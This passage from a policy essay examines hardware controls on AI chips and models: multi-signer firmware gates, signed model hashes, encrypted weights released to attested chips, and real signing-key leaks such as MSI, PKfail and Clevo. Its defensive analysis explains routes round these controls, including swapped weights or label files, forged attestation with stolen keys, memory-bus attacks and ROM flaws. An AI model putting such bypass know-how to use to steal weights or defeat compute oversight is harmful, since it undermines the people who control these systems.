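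NVIDIA has meanwhile introduced its own tracking. In late 2025, TRT World described optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA released it as Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The requirement departs from the optional software that NVIDIA defended in 2025, but the tool reports on chips and does not control what they may run.

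Before the Chip Security Act appeared, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae's account of the November interview, he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report on the same interview, also describes a valid licence as a condition for running the chip.

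None of these measures shares control among several signers. The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence give information to NVIDIA and the US government. Foster's plan, as reported, would require a chip to have a licence to operate, but it does not require several independent parties to approve that licence. If a single government agency issued the licences, whoever controlled that agency could shut down an opponent's data centre and keep their own running.

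Aarne and Petrie warn that licences for individual devices would give a government substantial power over particular users. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This rule would protect owners well against a vindictive government, but it would be a poor restraint on a general planning a coup, who would need only one friendly state to keep his chips running.

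## How far the signature reaches, and whether a rebuilt AI still runs

Even if nobody can override the signers, they control only the files that the device checks. Hardware sold today does not normally check the AI's weights, so the official who wants his drones to attack buses needs to replace only the weights, not the firmware.

### Where today's checks stop

The firmware on a data-centre GPU is the lowest of several software layers. The operating system and the driver run above it, on the host computer. An AI runtime, such as PyTorch, loads the weights and divides the model's work into steps. For each step, it sends the GPU a compute program, a short piece of code that might multiply two tables of numbers. The weights are some of the numbers these programs work on.

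The GPU checks only the firmware. It does not check the driver, which is why Gu and colleagues could add their monitoring code to it. Petrie and Aarne likewise distinguish firmware, which needs the manufacturer's signature, from software, which "can be easily modified or replaced". The host computer may use secure boot for its operating system, but this protection lasts only until the kernel, the core of the operating system, has booted (Corbet, 2020, *The integrity policy enforcement security module*). A GPU with signed firmware will therefore run any program its owner supplies, with any weights.

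The signers could draw their own line in one of three places:

- **Firmware only.** The device checks its firmware and nothing above it.
- **Closed list.** The device also refuses every program that the signers have not approved, including the operating system, the driver, the AI runtime and the compute programs.
- **Closed list plus model.** The approved programs also refuse any weights whose hash the signers have not approved.

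A check on the weights is useless without the closed list, because the official could otherwise write a program that loads his weights and skips the check.

### A closed list in one package

The simplest way to make a closed list is to put all the software in one file and sign the file. System Transparency, a project for making servers auditable, does this with a bootloader called stboot. Its operating-system package is a ZIP archive that contains the kernel and all the programs that run above it. A second, smaller file holds the signatures. A trust policy, stored with the bootloader, sets how many valid signatures a package needs. Before opening the archive, stboot works through these steps:

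1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the archive.
2. It takes each signature with its signer's certificate and checks that the certificate is in date and that a trusted root certificate vouches for it.
3. It checks that no two certificates contain the same public key.
4. It verifies the signature and, if it is valid, adds one to the count.
5. It boots the package only if the count reaches the minimum.

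Stboot is close to what a firmware gate needs, and it runs on ordinary servers. But it accepts any signer whose certificate was signed with the root's private key. Whoever holds that key could make three key pairs, issue a certificate for each and approve a package alone. A gate would have to split the root key among the signers, or store the signers' own public keys instead of a root certificate. The steps also don't check the package's version. An old package with a known fault would pass until its signers' certificates expired, so a gate would need separate rollback protection.

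Signing everything at startup achieves little if someone can change the system after it boots. *System Transparency* (Strömberg, 2019), the paper that introduced the design, therefore requires that a package offer no "interactive arbitrary access" and no other way to change the system's behaviour that an auditor could not predict by inspecting the package. Strömberg co-founded Mullvad, a virtual private network company whose customers have to trust that its servers do not record what they do online. His example is SSH, a tool for running commands on a remote computer. If an approved package includes SSH, the owner can boot it, log in and start recording customers' traffic, and every signature remains valid. Without SSH, the owner has to build a new package and have it approved.

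Strömberg also wants each package to carry a signature from a public log that nobody can edit, ideally run by an organisation independent of the owner. If a drone required the log's signature as well as those of three signers, it could not run software approved in secret. The army would not have to publish the software itself, since the log can record just its hash.

AI software makes it harder to restrict a device to a closed list of approved code. Much of it is written in Python, and a computer runs a Python script through an interpreter, a program that reads the script and carries it out. A device that checks the interpreter but not the scripts will run any script. *Verified Execution*, which describes the security design of Google's Fuchsia operating system, does not count interpreted scripts as executable code and relies on confining them. Fuchsia's policies also rarely allow programs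 to compile new code while they run, which AI runtimes often do for speed. The signers of a gate would have to approve the scripts and the compiled code in advance, and remove every means of running anything else.

Fuchsia allows approval of either exact files or a supplier who may then add files of its own, but a maker of single-purpose devices can restrict its devices to exact files. A firmware gate should also accept only exact files, because a supplier with standing permission from the signers could load the bus weights without asking them again.

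### Hashing a model

Besides the weights, a model usually includes other files, such as a configuration file or, for a language model, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers. On the drone, a text file might record that the network's output 3 means "armoured vehicle" and output 7 means "bus". The official could swap the two labels and redirect the attack without changing the weights, so the signers' approval has to cover all the files.

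*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A manifest lists every file in the model with its hash, and a digital signature covers the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format. To check a model, the verifier validates the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest. For a k-of-n rule, the signers could jointly produce a threshold signature, or each could sign the same manifest separately.

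Weights files can be very large, so Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests hashing portions of them. A hash tree is an efficient way to combine the results. Cut the weights into chunks c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and hash each one:

hᵢ = H(cᵢ).

The chunk hashes are then hashed in pairs, H(h₁ ‖ h₂), H(h₃ ‖ h₄) and so on, and the process repeats until a single value, the root hash, is left. The signers approve the root hash. Changing one weight changes the hash of its chunk and every hash on the path from there to the root.

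A 1-terabyte model cut into 1-megabyte chunks has a million chunks and a hash tree about 20 levels high. To check one chunk against the root, a device needs the chunk and about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes. If a model is too big for one accelerator and is split equally across eight, each can check its own share of the weights against the same root hash without reading the rest.

Checking a weights file takes at least as long as reading it. At 10 gigabytes a second, a device needs 100 seconds to read 1 terabyte. It has to read the weights anyway to load them, so hashing adds little delay if it keeps pace with the reading. One processor core hashing 2 gigabytes a second would need 500 seconds, but five cores working on different chunks would finish in 100. A drone's recogniser might be only 100 megabytes, which the drone could check in a tenth of a second at 1 gigabyte a second.

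The device should check the weights as it loads them. If it checks the file on the disk and loads it later, someone can swap the file in between. Fuchsia's file system identifies each file by the root of its hash tree and verifies the content against that root, so a program that requests an approved file cannot receive a different one.

NVIDIA already signs models in this format, and according to the Coalition for Secure AI, it has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. But customers have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has them download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a command that reports an error if the files don't match. Even after an error, the customer can load the model and the GPU will run it. For the signature to act as a gate, the approved runtime would have to check it and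 refuse to continue if the check failed.

### Every new version needs approval

Developers constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further on new examples) and quantise them (store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer). Any such change alters the hash. The Coalition for Secure AI holds that the producer must sign every derived model again, and a gate would enforce this, because the device would reject the new file until it was signed.

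A model is harder for the signers to review than a program because they cannot read its weights as they can source code. They also cannot easily confirm the file by retraining the model, since two training runs on the same data seldom give identical weights. They have to rely on tests and training records. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but also describes signed statements that tie a test result to a particular hash. The signers should insist that testers use the exact file that will go on the drone, because a quantised copy may confuse ambulances with armoured vehicles more often than the original.

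An insider could also alter the model between training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model as early as possible, at the end of training, and again at publication. If the two hashes differ, the signers know they have to find out why.

### Orders and other data

None of the three scopes covers the data people give to approved software. A drone with approved firmware, programs and weights still has to receive a mission. If the mission file specifies an attack on armoured vehicles within a certain area, a general can draw that area around the barracks of a regiment that opposes him, and the drone will still pass every hash check and take off.

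How much freedom this gives him depends on the model. A network that recognises only armoured vehicles cannot pick out buses, whatever the mission file contains. A more general model might accept a target described in ordinary words, and then he could change "tank" to "bus" by editing the prompt, without changing the hash. Strömberg's rule that an auditor should be able to predict the system's behaviour from the package excludes SSH, and by the same reasoning it excludes a weapon that will attack whatever its operator describes. Signers who want their approval to restrict a drone's targets should approve only narrow models.

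The problem is worse in a data centre, where the hardware is meant to run general-purpose models. An AI company's approved model may write hospital software for one user and look for weaknesses in a parliament's network for another. The signers could require a model trained to refuse the second request, but they would then be relying on its training, and the firmware gate was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

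Some inputs change rarely enough to sign. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies the model-signing format to skills, which are folders of standing instructions and scripts for AI agents. A drone's signed manifest could similarly include a list of permitted target types and a map of the areas where it may release weapons. The approved software would then reject any mission outside those limits. A commander at the front would still choose targets within them, since he cannot wait for three signatures each time.

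Attackers can also attack a device through its inputs, which Fuchsia's designers treat as a separate problem from verifying files at startup. If a mission file exploits a bug in the approved program that reads it, restarting the drone helps only until the attacker sends the file again.

### The rebuilding test

An official without the key to an encrypted model can train another or download an open one, whose developer has published the weights. If open models are nearly as good, he loses little by using one.

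Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with.

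The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which would matter to an insider planning to hack his opponents.

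Encryption therefore delays someone who wants a frontier model for general work by perhaps four to eight months. That delay could be decisive if the encrypted model were the first with some dangerous ability and the keyholders used the time to prepare. It would matter much less for the drone, because recognising a bus from the air requires very little of the general ability that Epoch AI's index measures. The official's engineers could probably adapt a small open vision model using labelled photographs.

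Encryption fails the rebuilding test because the official can run his own model without any key. A firmware-only gate also fails because his weights and programs are in the layers above the firmware.

A closed list of approved programs does better, because the device won't run a new program written for the rebuilt AI. But the official may not need a new program. If an approved runtime opens any weights file, he can train a bus recogniser with the same structure as the army's and run it there. The signers can prevent this by approving only programs with the weights built in. An stboot package that contained the model would work this way, because the signatures would cover the weights too, provided that its programs loaded no weights from outside the package. Otherwise, the signers have to add the model's hash to the check. The bus weights then fail to match, and the official needs approval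 from three of the five signers.

| Protection | New weights for the existing program | A different AI with its own program | A new order to the approved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | Runs | Runs | Runs once the keyholders release the key |
| Firmware only | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Closed list | Runs if the program opens outside weights files | Refused | Runs |
| Closed list plus model | Refused | Refused | Runs |

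The refusals apply only to gated machines, so the signature does not stop anyone from running the rebuilt model on a chip without a gate.

### What a closed list costs

Since version 6.12, Linux has had a feature for making closed lists, called Integrity Policy Enforcement. An administrator can use it to allow only programs from storage that the system protects against alteration, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Landing Integrity Policy Enforcement "IPE" Module*. Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends it for fixed-function devices, such as a data-centre firewall, where the owner builds and installs all the software. It describes general-purpose use as "a long-way off". One obstacle, according to Microsoft's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, is that developers sign most software packages but not the individual files inside them, so ordinary installation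 tools would need major changes.

A weapon computer does one job, the army controls everything on it, and nobody needs to install a new program in the field. If an army has five models of drone and updates each one twice a year, the signers have ten releases a year to review.

Programs change constantly on a development cluster, where engineers build new models. If 100 engineers each try ten altered programs a day, a three-of-five rule requires 3,000 signatures a day, too many for the signers to read the code. Training also changes the weights at every step, so there is no finished file to hash, and a training program has to be free to run weights that nobody has approved.

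Petrie and Aarne consider a looser version, in which developers can reach the accelerators only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The signers would approve the framework once, and engineers could then combine its functions as they liked. The framework might require them to declare a model's size before training it, or leave out operations that would allow forbidden work. But requiring a full description of the calculation in advance would exclude some current designs, such as sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the network run. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, but warn that it may contain vulnerabilities because it was not designed to be secure.

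Another of their proposals lets engineers run any program but limits the total computation behind a result. The accelerators would keep a joint count of the operations that could have contributed to their output and stop at a limit such as 10²⁶. To keep a developer from splitting a large training run into several smaller ones, the system could hold incoming data for three months unless an auditor had vouched for it. They estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take at least 30 months.

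A limit of this kind would obstruct an insider who wanted to train a frontier model from scratch. It would do less to stop one who fine-tuned an open model, which takes far less computation. The open model's weights would count as outside data, so the insider might have to wait three months to use them. But Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of data without delay, and the weights of a model that recognises buses might be small enough.

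The signers could also approve jobs by size, regardless of content. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe for encrypting the links between accelerators, each device can request permission from an outside authority before it sends data to the others. Engineers could then experiment freely on a few accelerators but would need approval to connect thousands. This would restrict training, which needs fast links between many chips, much more than it would restrict the use of a finished model. An insider could still run 10,000 copies of an automated hacker, each on its own small group of accelerators, without needing approval to connect the groups.

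An AI company would more plausibly put the full closed list on the machines that serve finished models to customers and leave a smaller cluster open for research. But the research cluster can run finished models too, so an insider with sole control of it could run an open model there without any signatures. The protection would depend on how small the company kept that cluster and who else could see what was running on it.

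## Theft of weights, signing keys and chips

A firmware gate leaves the weights readable, so a thief can copy them and run them on any chip without a gate. The signature helps the thief slightly, because customers can use it to confirm that the copy is genuine. Encryption protects the weights better, at least until someone decrypts them for use. The comparison between the gate and encryption is different for theft of signing keys or chips.

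### How weight encryption works

The owner of a model generates a random key K, usually 256 bits long, and computes

C = Enc(K, W),

where W is the weights file. Anyone with K can recover the weights as W = Dec(K, C). Anyone without it would have to guess among 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. If the owner then deletes every readable copy of W, he has to guard only the 32 bytes of K, which is much easier than guarding a terabyte that many servers need to read.

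Five people can share K as they would a signing key, so that any three can recover it. But unlike a FROST signing key, which the signers never reassemble, K has to reach the machine that runs the model in one piece. The machine then decrypts the weights into its memory. If someone who controls the machine copies K or W at that point, he no longer needs the keyholders. The keyholders can't undo the release by encrypting the weights under a new key, because that doesn't affect a copy that has already been taken.

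Weights are harder to protect on a drone, which may have to decrypt them while out of contact. If the army stores the decryption key K in every drone, an enemy who recovers a wreck has the encrypted weights and only needs to extract K from the chip. Giving each drone its own key would not help much, because all the drones carry the same weights and extracting one key would expose them. It would be safer to load K before each flight into memory that loses its contents when the power fails.

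Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a paper from a mentored research programme, that secure boot stores no secrets on the device. So an enemy who takes a gated drone apart can learn everything in its memory without gaining any power to approve software for the other drones.

### How thieves get weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, is the fullest public account of weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers had already used most of them against real systems of some kind. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a less secure copy of the weights. Others include bribery, extortion and an armed break-in. A USB cable sold for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

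Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, and an estimate that generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a model of that kind costs less than half a cent. RAND also says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly, citing leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

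Encryption defeats someone who steals a disk or a backup, or who intercepts the file between two data centres. It does little against someone who takes over the account of an employee with permission to use the weights. RAND sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker, and encrypting stored weights belongs to the lowest:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protection for the weights |
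|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of stored weights, as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Keys in a dedicated management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
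| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

In 2024 the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, but it was not yet ready for production. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is an informed opinion, because no company publishes its level.

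Limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of frontier models. If a data centre's hardware lets out no more than 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs at least 11.6 days to copy a 1-terabyte file, which gives the guards that long to notice. Copying a 100-megabyte recognition model for a drone would take 100 seconds. Even for large models, the experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

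The list of 38 includes a military takeover. In a coup, soldiers who seize a working data centre would find machines that already have the weights in memory and staff who know how to run them. The keyholders can refuse to release K again after a restart, but the soldiers may see no reason to restart the machines. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

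A thief can get much of a model's value without stealing its weights. In distillation, he sends the model many questions and trains a second model on its answers. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, because he needs only ordinary access to the model.

A thief could also steal the methods that produced the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Methods spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights can stay on a few guarded servers. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to rebuild a model. From 2012 to 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so someone who steals the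 weights may also learn how to build the next model.

### The MSI leak

The most instructive thefts of signing keys involve Intel Boot Guard, the secure boot feature on many PCs. Code signed by Intel checks the first piece of the PC's firmware before that piece runs. The PC's manufacturer holds the root private key for that firmware, and fuses in the chipset store a hash of the matching public key.

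In March 2023 a ransomware gang called Money Message broke into the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI and claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data. It demanded $4 million and, when nobody paid, began publishing the data, which included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), an analysis by the firmware security company Binarly, also reports Intel Boot Guard keys for 166 products, while Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* gives 116.

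Anyone with a leaked Boot Guard key can sign altered firmware that the affected computers will accept. MSI could not solve this with an update, because nobody can change the hash in the fuses. Binarly says revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly, 2025) gives the fuses as the reason that current devices remain vulnerable to leaks from years ago.

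The immediate danger was smaller than this suggests. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no malicious code from the breach. Bud Broomhead, head of the security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading that the threat was relatively low because an attacker would have to take several more steps, such as getting the altered firmware onto each computer. That is an obstacle for a criminal working remotely, but not for a general whose own technicians install the drones' software.

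Two years later, CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reported that the computer maker Clevo had included its private Boot Guard keys in software it released to the public. Other brands sell computers with Clevo's firmware, and Matrosov and Pagani list affected models from Gigabyte and XPG. Binarly learned of the possible leak in March 2025. By mid-October, Clevo had reportedly taken the software down but had announced no remedy for computers already in use.

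### PKfail

Binarly disclosed PKfail in July 2024. It involved the UEFI Platform Key, which manufacturers can replace. This key is at the top of UEFI's lists of trusted signers, so its holder can change all the others. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many computer makers, included test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in the sample code it gave them. AMI expected each manufacturer to replace the test key with its own, but many never did.

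Someone, probably an employee of a manufacturer that worked for several brands, then published the private half of one test key on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Only a four-character password protected it. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the files appeared in January 2023 and stayed up until June. The key had therefore been exposed for about 18 months before the public warning.

Binarly's *PKfail* lists almost 900 affected device models and 22 different untrusted keys, though Binarly found the private key for only one of them. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained an untrusted key. The oldest of these dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. The share was similar among images that members of the public uploaded for checking (1,380 of 13,125). LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), slides from a security conference, reports such keys on cash machines, payment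 terminals and voting machines as well as PCs.

Manufacturers could fix the problem with a firmware update, and Supermicro said in early July 2024 that its latest versions no longer had it. Intel said its affected products were no longer supported. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) lists 15 companies, nine of which still had the status "unknown" at its last revision in January 2025. Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no new cases by October 2025, but a computer with old firmware keeps the bad key until its owner installs an update.

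If the signers' keys are fixed in a device's fuses, an attacker can't replace them, but the signers can't replace a stolen key either. If the list of keys can be changed, the signers can replace a stolen key, but the change has to reach every device. Requiring signatures from three of five keys makes either arrangement safer, because one stolen key is not enough to approve firmware.

### What three of five gains

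Suppose that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each signer's key in a given year, and that each theft is independent of the others. With a single signer, the drone's protection fails with probability 5%. With five signers and a threshold of three, he needs at least three keys, and the probability of his getting them is

P = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four keys he steals. The rule makes a successful theft about 43 times less likely than it would be with a single key. By contrast, if any one of 16 keys could approve firmware, as on Jetson Thor, he would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

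The calculation covers only one year, and stolen keys accumulate. A thief who copies a private key leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. If the signers keep the same keys for ten years, the chance that the thief has any particular one rises to 40%, and the chance that he has at least three rises to 32%. By then the three-of-five rule is hardly better than a single key. If the signers replace all five keys every year and every device stops accepting the old ones, the chance that he holds three usable keys at any point in the decade is only about 1.2%. Regular replacement therefore matters about as much as the number of signers, and it has to happen even when nobody suspects a theft.

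The assumption that signers are independent is at least as important. If several signers keep their keys in the same office, a single burglary can expose them all, and three keys are enough to approve anything.

| How the five signers keep their keys | Chance of losing three or more in a year |
|---|---|
| All separately | 0.12% |
| Two keys in one place, the rest separately | 0.72% |
| Three keys in one place, the rest separately | 5% |
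| All separately, plus a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all five | 1.1% |

In each row, the thief has a 5% chance of getting into each place. The last row adds a fault in something all the signers use, such as one model of signing device. Even at 1%, this fault accounts for most of the thief's chance of success, so adding a sixth or seventh signer with the same device would help very little.

Manufacturers have repeatedly made the mistake of sharing keys. PKfail spread because competing companies took their test keys from one supplier. In 2022, a Boot Guard key leaked from Lenovo's manufacturer LCFC. Binarly found the same key on devices from Intel and Supermicro, and suspected that Intel had been generating keys for its customers. But when asked about the MSI leak, Intel told Decipher that each manufacturer generates its own keys (*Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data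 Leak*).

According to Matrosov and Pagani, Google researchers discovered that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication in several generations of processors. Without stealing a key, the researchers could make updates that the processors accepted as valid for their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

Signers should therefore buy their signing devices from different makers, generate their keys with different software and store them in different places. These measures don't protect them from coercion. If all the signers live in the capital, a general who has taken it could arrest three of them in one night, so his chances of getting each key are closely correlated. He needs only three keys, so at least three of the five signers should be out of his reach.

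Thieves can steal shares of K too, and the same arithmetic applies. Three stolen shares let a thief read any encrypted copy he has, and this access is permanent. If he steals three signing keys instead, he can approve harmful software for devices he can reach, but the signers can still limit the harm by changing the list.

### Stolen chips

A gated chip that is stolen still runs only what its signers have approved. If a thief steals a drone approved to run only a recogniser for armoured vehicles, he can't make it attack buses. He may still be able to use it against armoured vehicles, since the gate doesn't check who is flying it. If the drone also needed an operating licence, it would be grounded once the licence expired.

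A gate that checks only firmware would let a thief run any open model on a stolen accelerator. A closed list that covers models as well as firmware would limit him to models the signers have approved, but an approved chatbot may be good enough for him.

Encrypting the previous owner's model does not stop a thief from using a stolen chip for something else. It does stop the thief from recovering that model from an unplugged server, provided the key was only in memory that has since lost its contents. Neither protection matters to a thief who wants to sell the chips for parts.

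If he keeps the chips instead, the gate has to stop him from making them accept unsigned code, and encryption has to keep him from extracting any key stored inside them.

### Releasing the key to approved firmware

The two designs can work together. The owner encrypts the weights, and the keyholders release K only to a chip that proves it is running firmware the signers have approved. The proof is an attestation report. Call the chip's private attestation key sk_c, and let M be the hashes of all the software it has loaded. The procedure runs as follows:

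1. Three of the five signers approve a version of the firmware and the programs above it. The keyholders add its expected hashes to a list.
2. The chip starts, checks the signatures and refuses to continue if there are fewer than three.
3. It records M and generates a temporary key pair, keeping the private half inside protected memory.
4. A keyholder sends it a fresh random number N.
5. The chip returns M, N and the temporary public key pk_t, with the signature Sign(sk_c, H(M ‖ N ‖ pk_t)).
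6. The keyholder checks that a genuine chip made the signature, that N is the number he sent and that M is on the list.
7. If everything matches, he sends Enc(pk_t, K). Only that chip can decrypt it.
8. The chip recovers K and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The signature covers pk_t because otherwise an attacker could attach his own public key to an honest chip's report, and the keyholder would encrypt K for him.

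If one administrator runs the service that does the checking, he can release K to anyone, whatever the signers have approved. Instead, five keyholders could each hold a share of K, check the report independently and send only their own share, encrypted with pk_t. The chip reconstructs K from any three shares inside its protected memory. Once the owner has deleted his original, the complete key exists only inside the chip.

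The keyholders should also keep their own list of hashes. If they accept any firmware with three valid signatures, a thief with three signing keys can approve firmware that copies the weights to him, and the keyholders will release K to it. With a separate list, the thief also has to deceive the keyholders.

Combining the gate with key release closes a gap in each design. A stolen file is useless on an ungated chip because the thief has no key, and any machine that receives the key runs software that the signers have checked for ways to export the weights. With key release alone, the official could load another model on the same machine, but the gate blocks it if the signature covers both programs and weights. He can still run the rebuilt model on an ungated chip. The combination also does not stop distillation or protect the weights from a bug in the approved software.

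The American think tank IFP proposes fitting chips with the sealed enclosure and secure processor from Petrie and colleagues' design, and making models that run only on chips with both. It suggests that American companies could then export chips widely without giving up control of the models. IFP estimates that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over.

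### Apple and NVIDIA

Apple already operates a partial example. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only a server with approved software can read it, and accepts a server only if its attested software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The servers also use secure boot. But the system protects the secrecy of the user's request, while Apple keeps control of the model. Apple also makes the chips, signs the software and writes the phone software that checks the servers, so it needs no other party's agreement.

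NVIDIA's confidential computing can protect the weights. A group of keyholders could use the eight-step procedure today on machines that support it, with NVIDIA's signature replacing those of the three signers in the second step. However, the operator could still run any other model on the GPU.

### Attacks on memory encryption

In 2025 several academic teams showed how that protection can fail. Confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors encrypts data before it reaches the server's memory modules, so that someone with access to the machine cannot read it there. The researchers placed inexpensive equipment between the processor and the memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted data. For speed, the processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, and the resulting patterns revealed secrets. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestation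 reports.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this type out of scope for the feature. That is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company's guards, but here the person to be restrained may be the guards' employer.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can receive K without running the approved firmware. He forges a report that lists the right hashes and attaches his own temporary public key. As Ruiloba Portilla notes, attestation depends on a secret inside the chip, and anyone who exposes it can forge reports. The boot check does not depend on such a secret, so these attacks would not by themselves make a gated chip run unsigned firmware.

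A single compromised chip also does more damage when the attacker wants the weights than when he wants to run his own software. Suppose that 10,000 chips may receive K and that an attacker has a 1-in-1,000 chance of extracting the attestation key from each. He will probably succeed with about ten of them, and the chance that he succeeds with at least one is over 99.99%. One success gives him the weights, which he can copy anywhere. If he defeats the gate on ten chips, the other 9,990 still won't run his software. Keyholders can reduce the risk to the weights by releasing K to as few chips as possible, in buildings that somebody else guards.

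### One root of trust

Even if the signers and the keyholders are different people, both groups depend on the same chip. Its ROM checks the signatures and begins the measurements, and the chip signs its reports using a secret that the manufacturer put in it. If someone at the factory has altered the ROM, the chip can run firmware that the signers didn't approve and report that it is running the approved version. The keyholders would then send their shares to that machine.

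The manufacturer also issues the certificates that identify genuine chips. If its certificate key leaks, a thief could simulate a chip in software, certify it and request K. The gate would not stop him, because it runs only on physical chips. The signers could make this harder by recording each chip's attestation public key when they check the fuses at the factory. The keyholders could then refuse requests from any chip whose public key is not on that record, but they would still have to trust the factory not to have kept copies of the matching private keys.

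The keyholders could also require a report from a second chip made by another supplier. This would help only if the second chip observed the first chip's firmware directly. If it just repeated the first chip's report, one altered ROM would be enough to falsify both reports.

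## Altering or replacing the hardware

The keyholders and the signers both depend on the chip running its checks correctly, but the person they want to restrain may have physical access to it. Unlike a remote attacker, who can only send data to the chip, he can also disturb its voltage, attach instruments to its wires and open its package. He can ruin a hundred chips while learning how to defeat one, and if he commands the army that owns them, he may not need to hide what he is doing. If he can't defeat the chip, he can replace it with one that has no gate.

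*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into three groups by their resources. Companies trying to avoid a rule mostly look for flaws in firmware and logic. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but only one chip at a time, so the paper considers state tampering with the design or the factory a more serious threat. An official planning a coup could belong to any of these groups, depending on how much of the state already works for him. Today's accelerators would not delay him for long. The paper cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features, designed for customers who share a cloud, don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

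### Flaws in the boot code

Nobody can rewrite a ROM, which prevents attackers from altering it but also stops the maker from correcting a mistake. In 2018 two groups published a flaw in the ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console and some early Jetson modules. *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a threat catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, describes the flaw as a buffer overflow, in which excess input is written into memory meant for something else. It let anyone with physical access to a console run firmware that the signature check should have refused.

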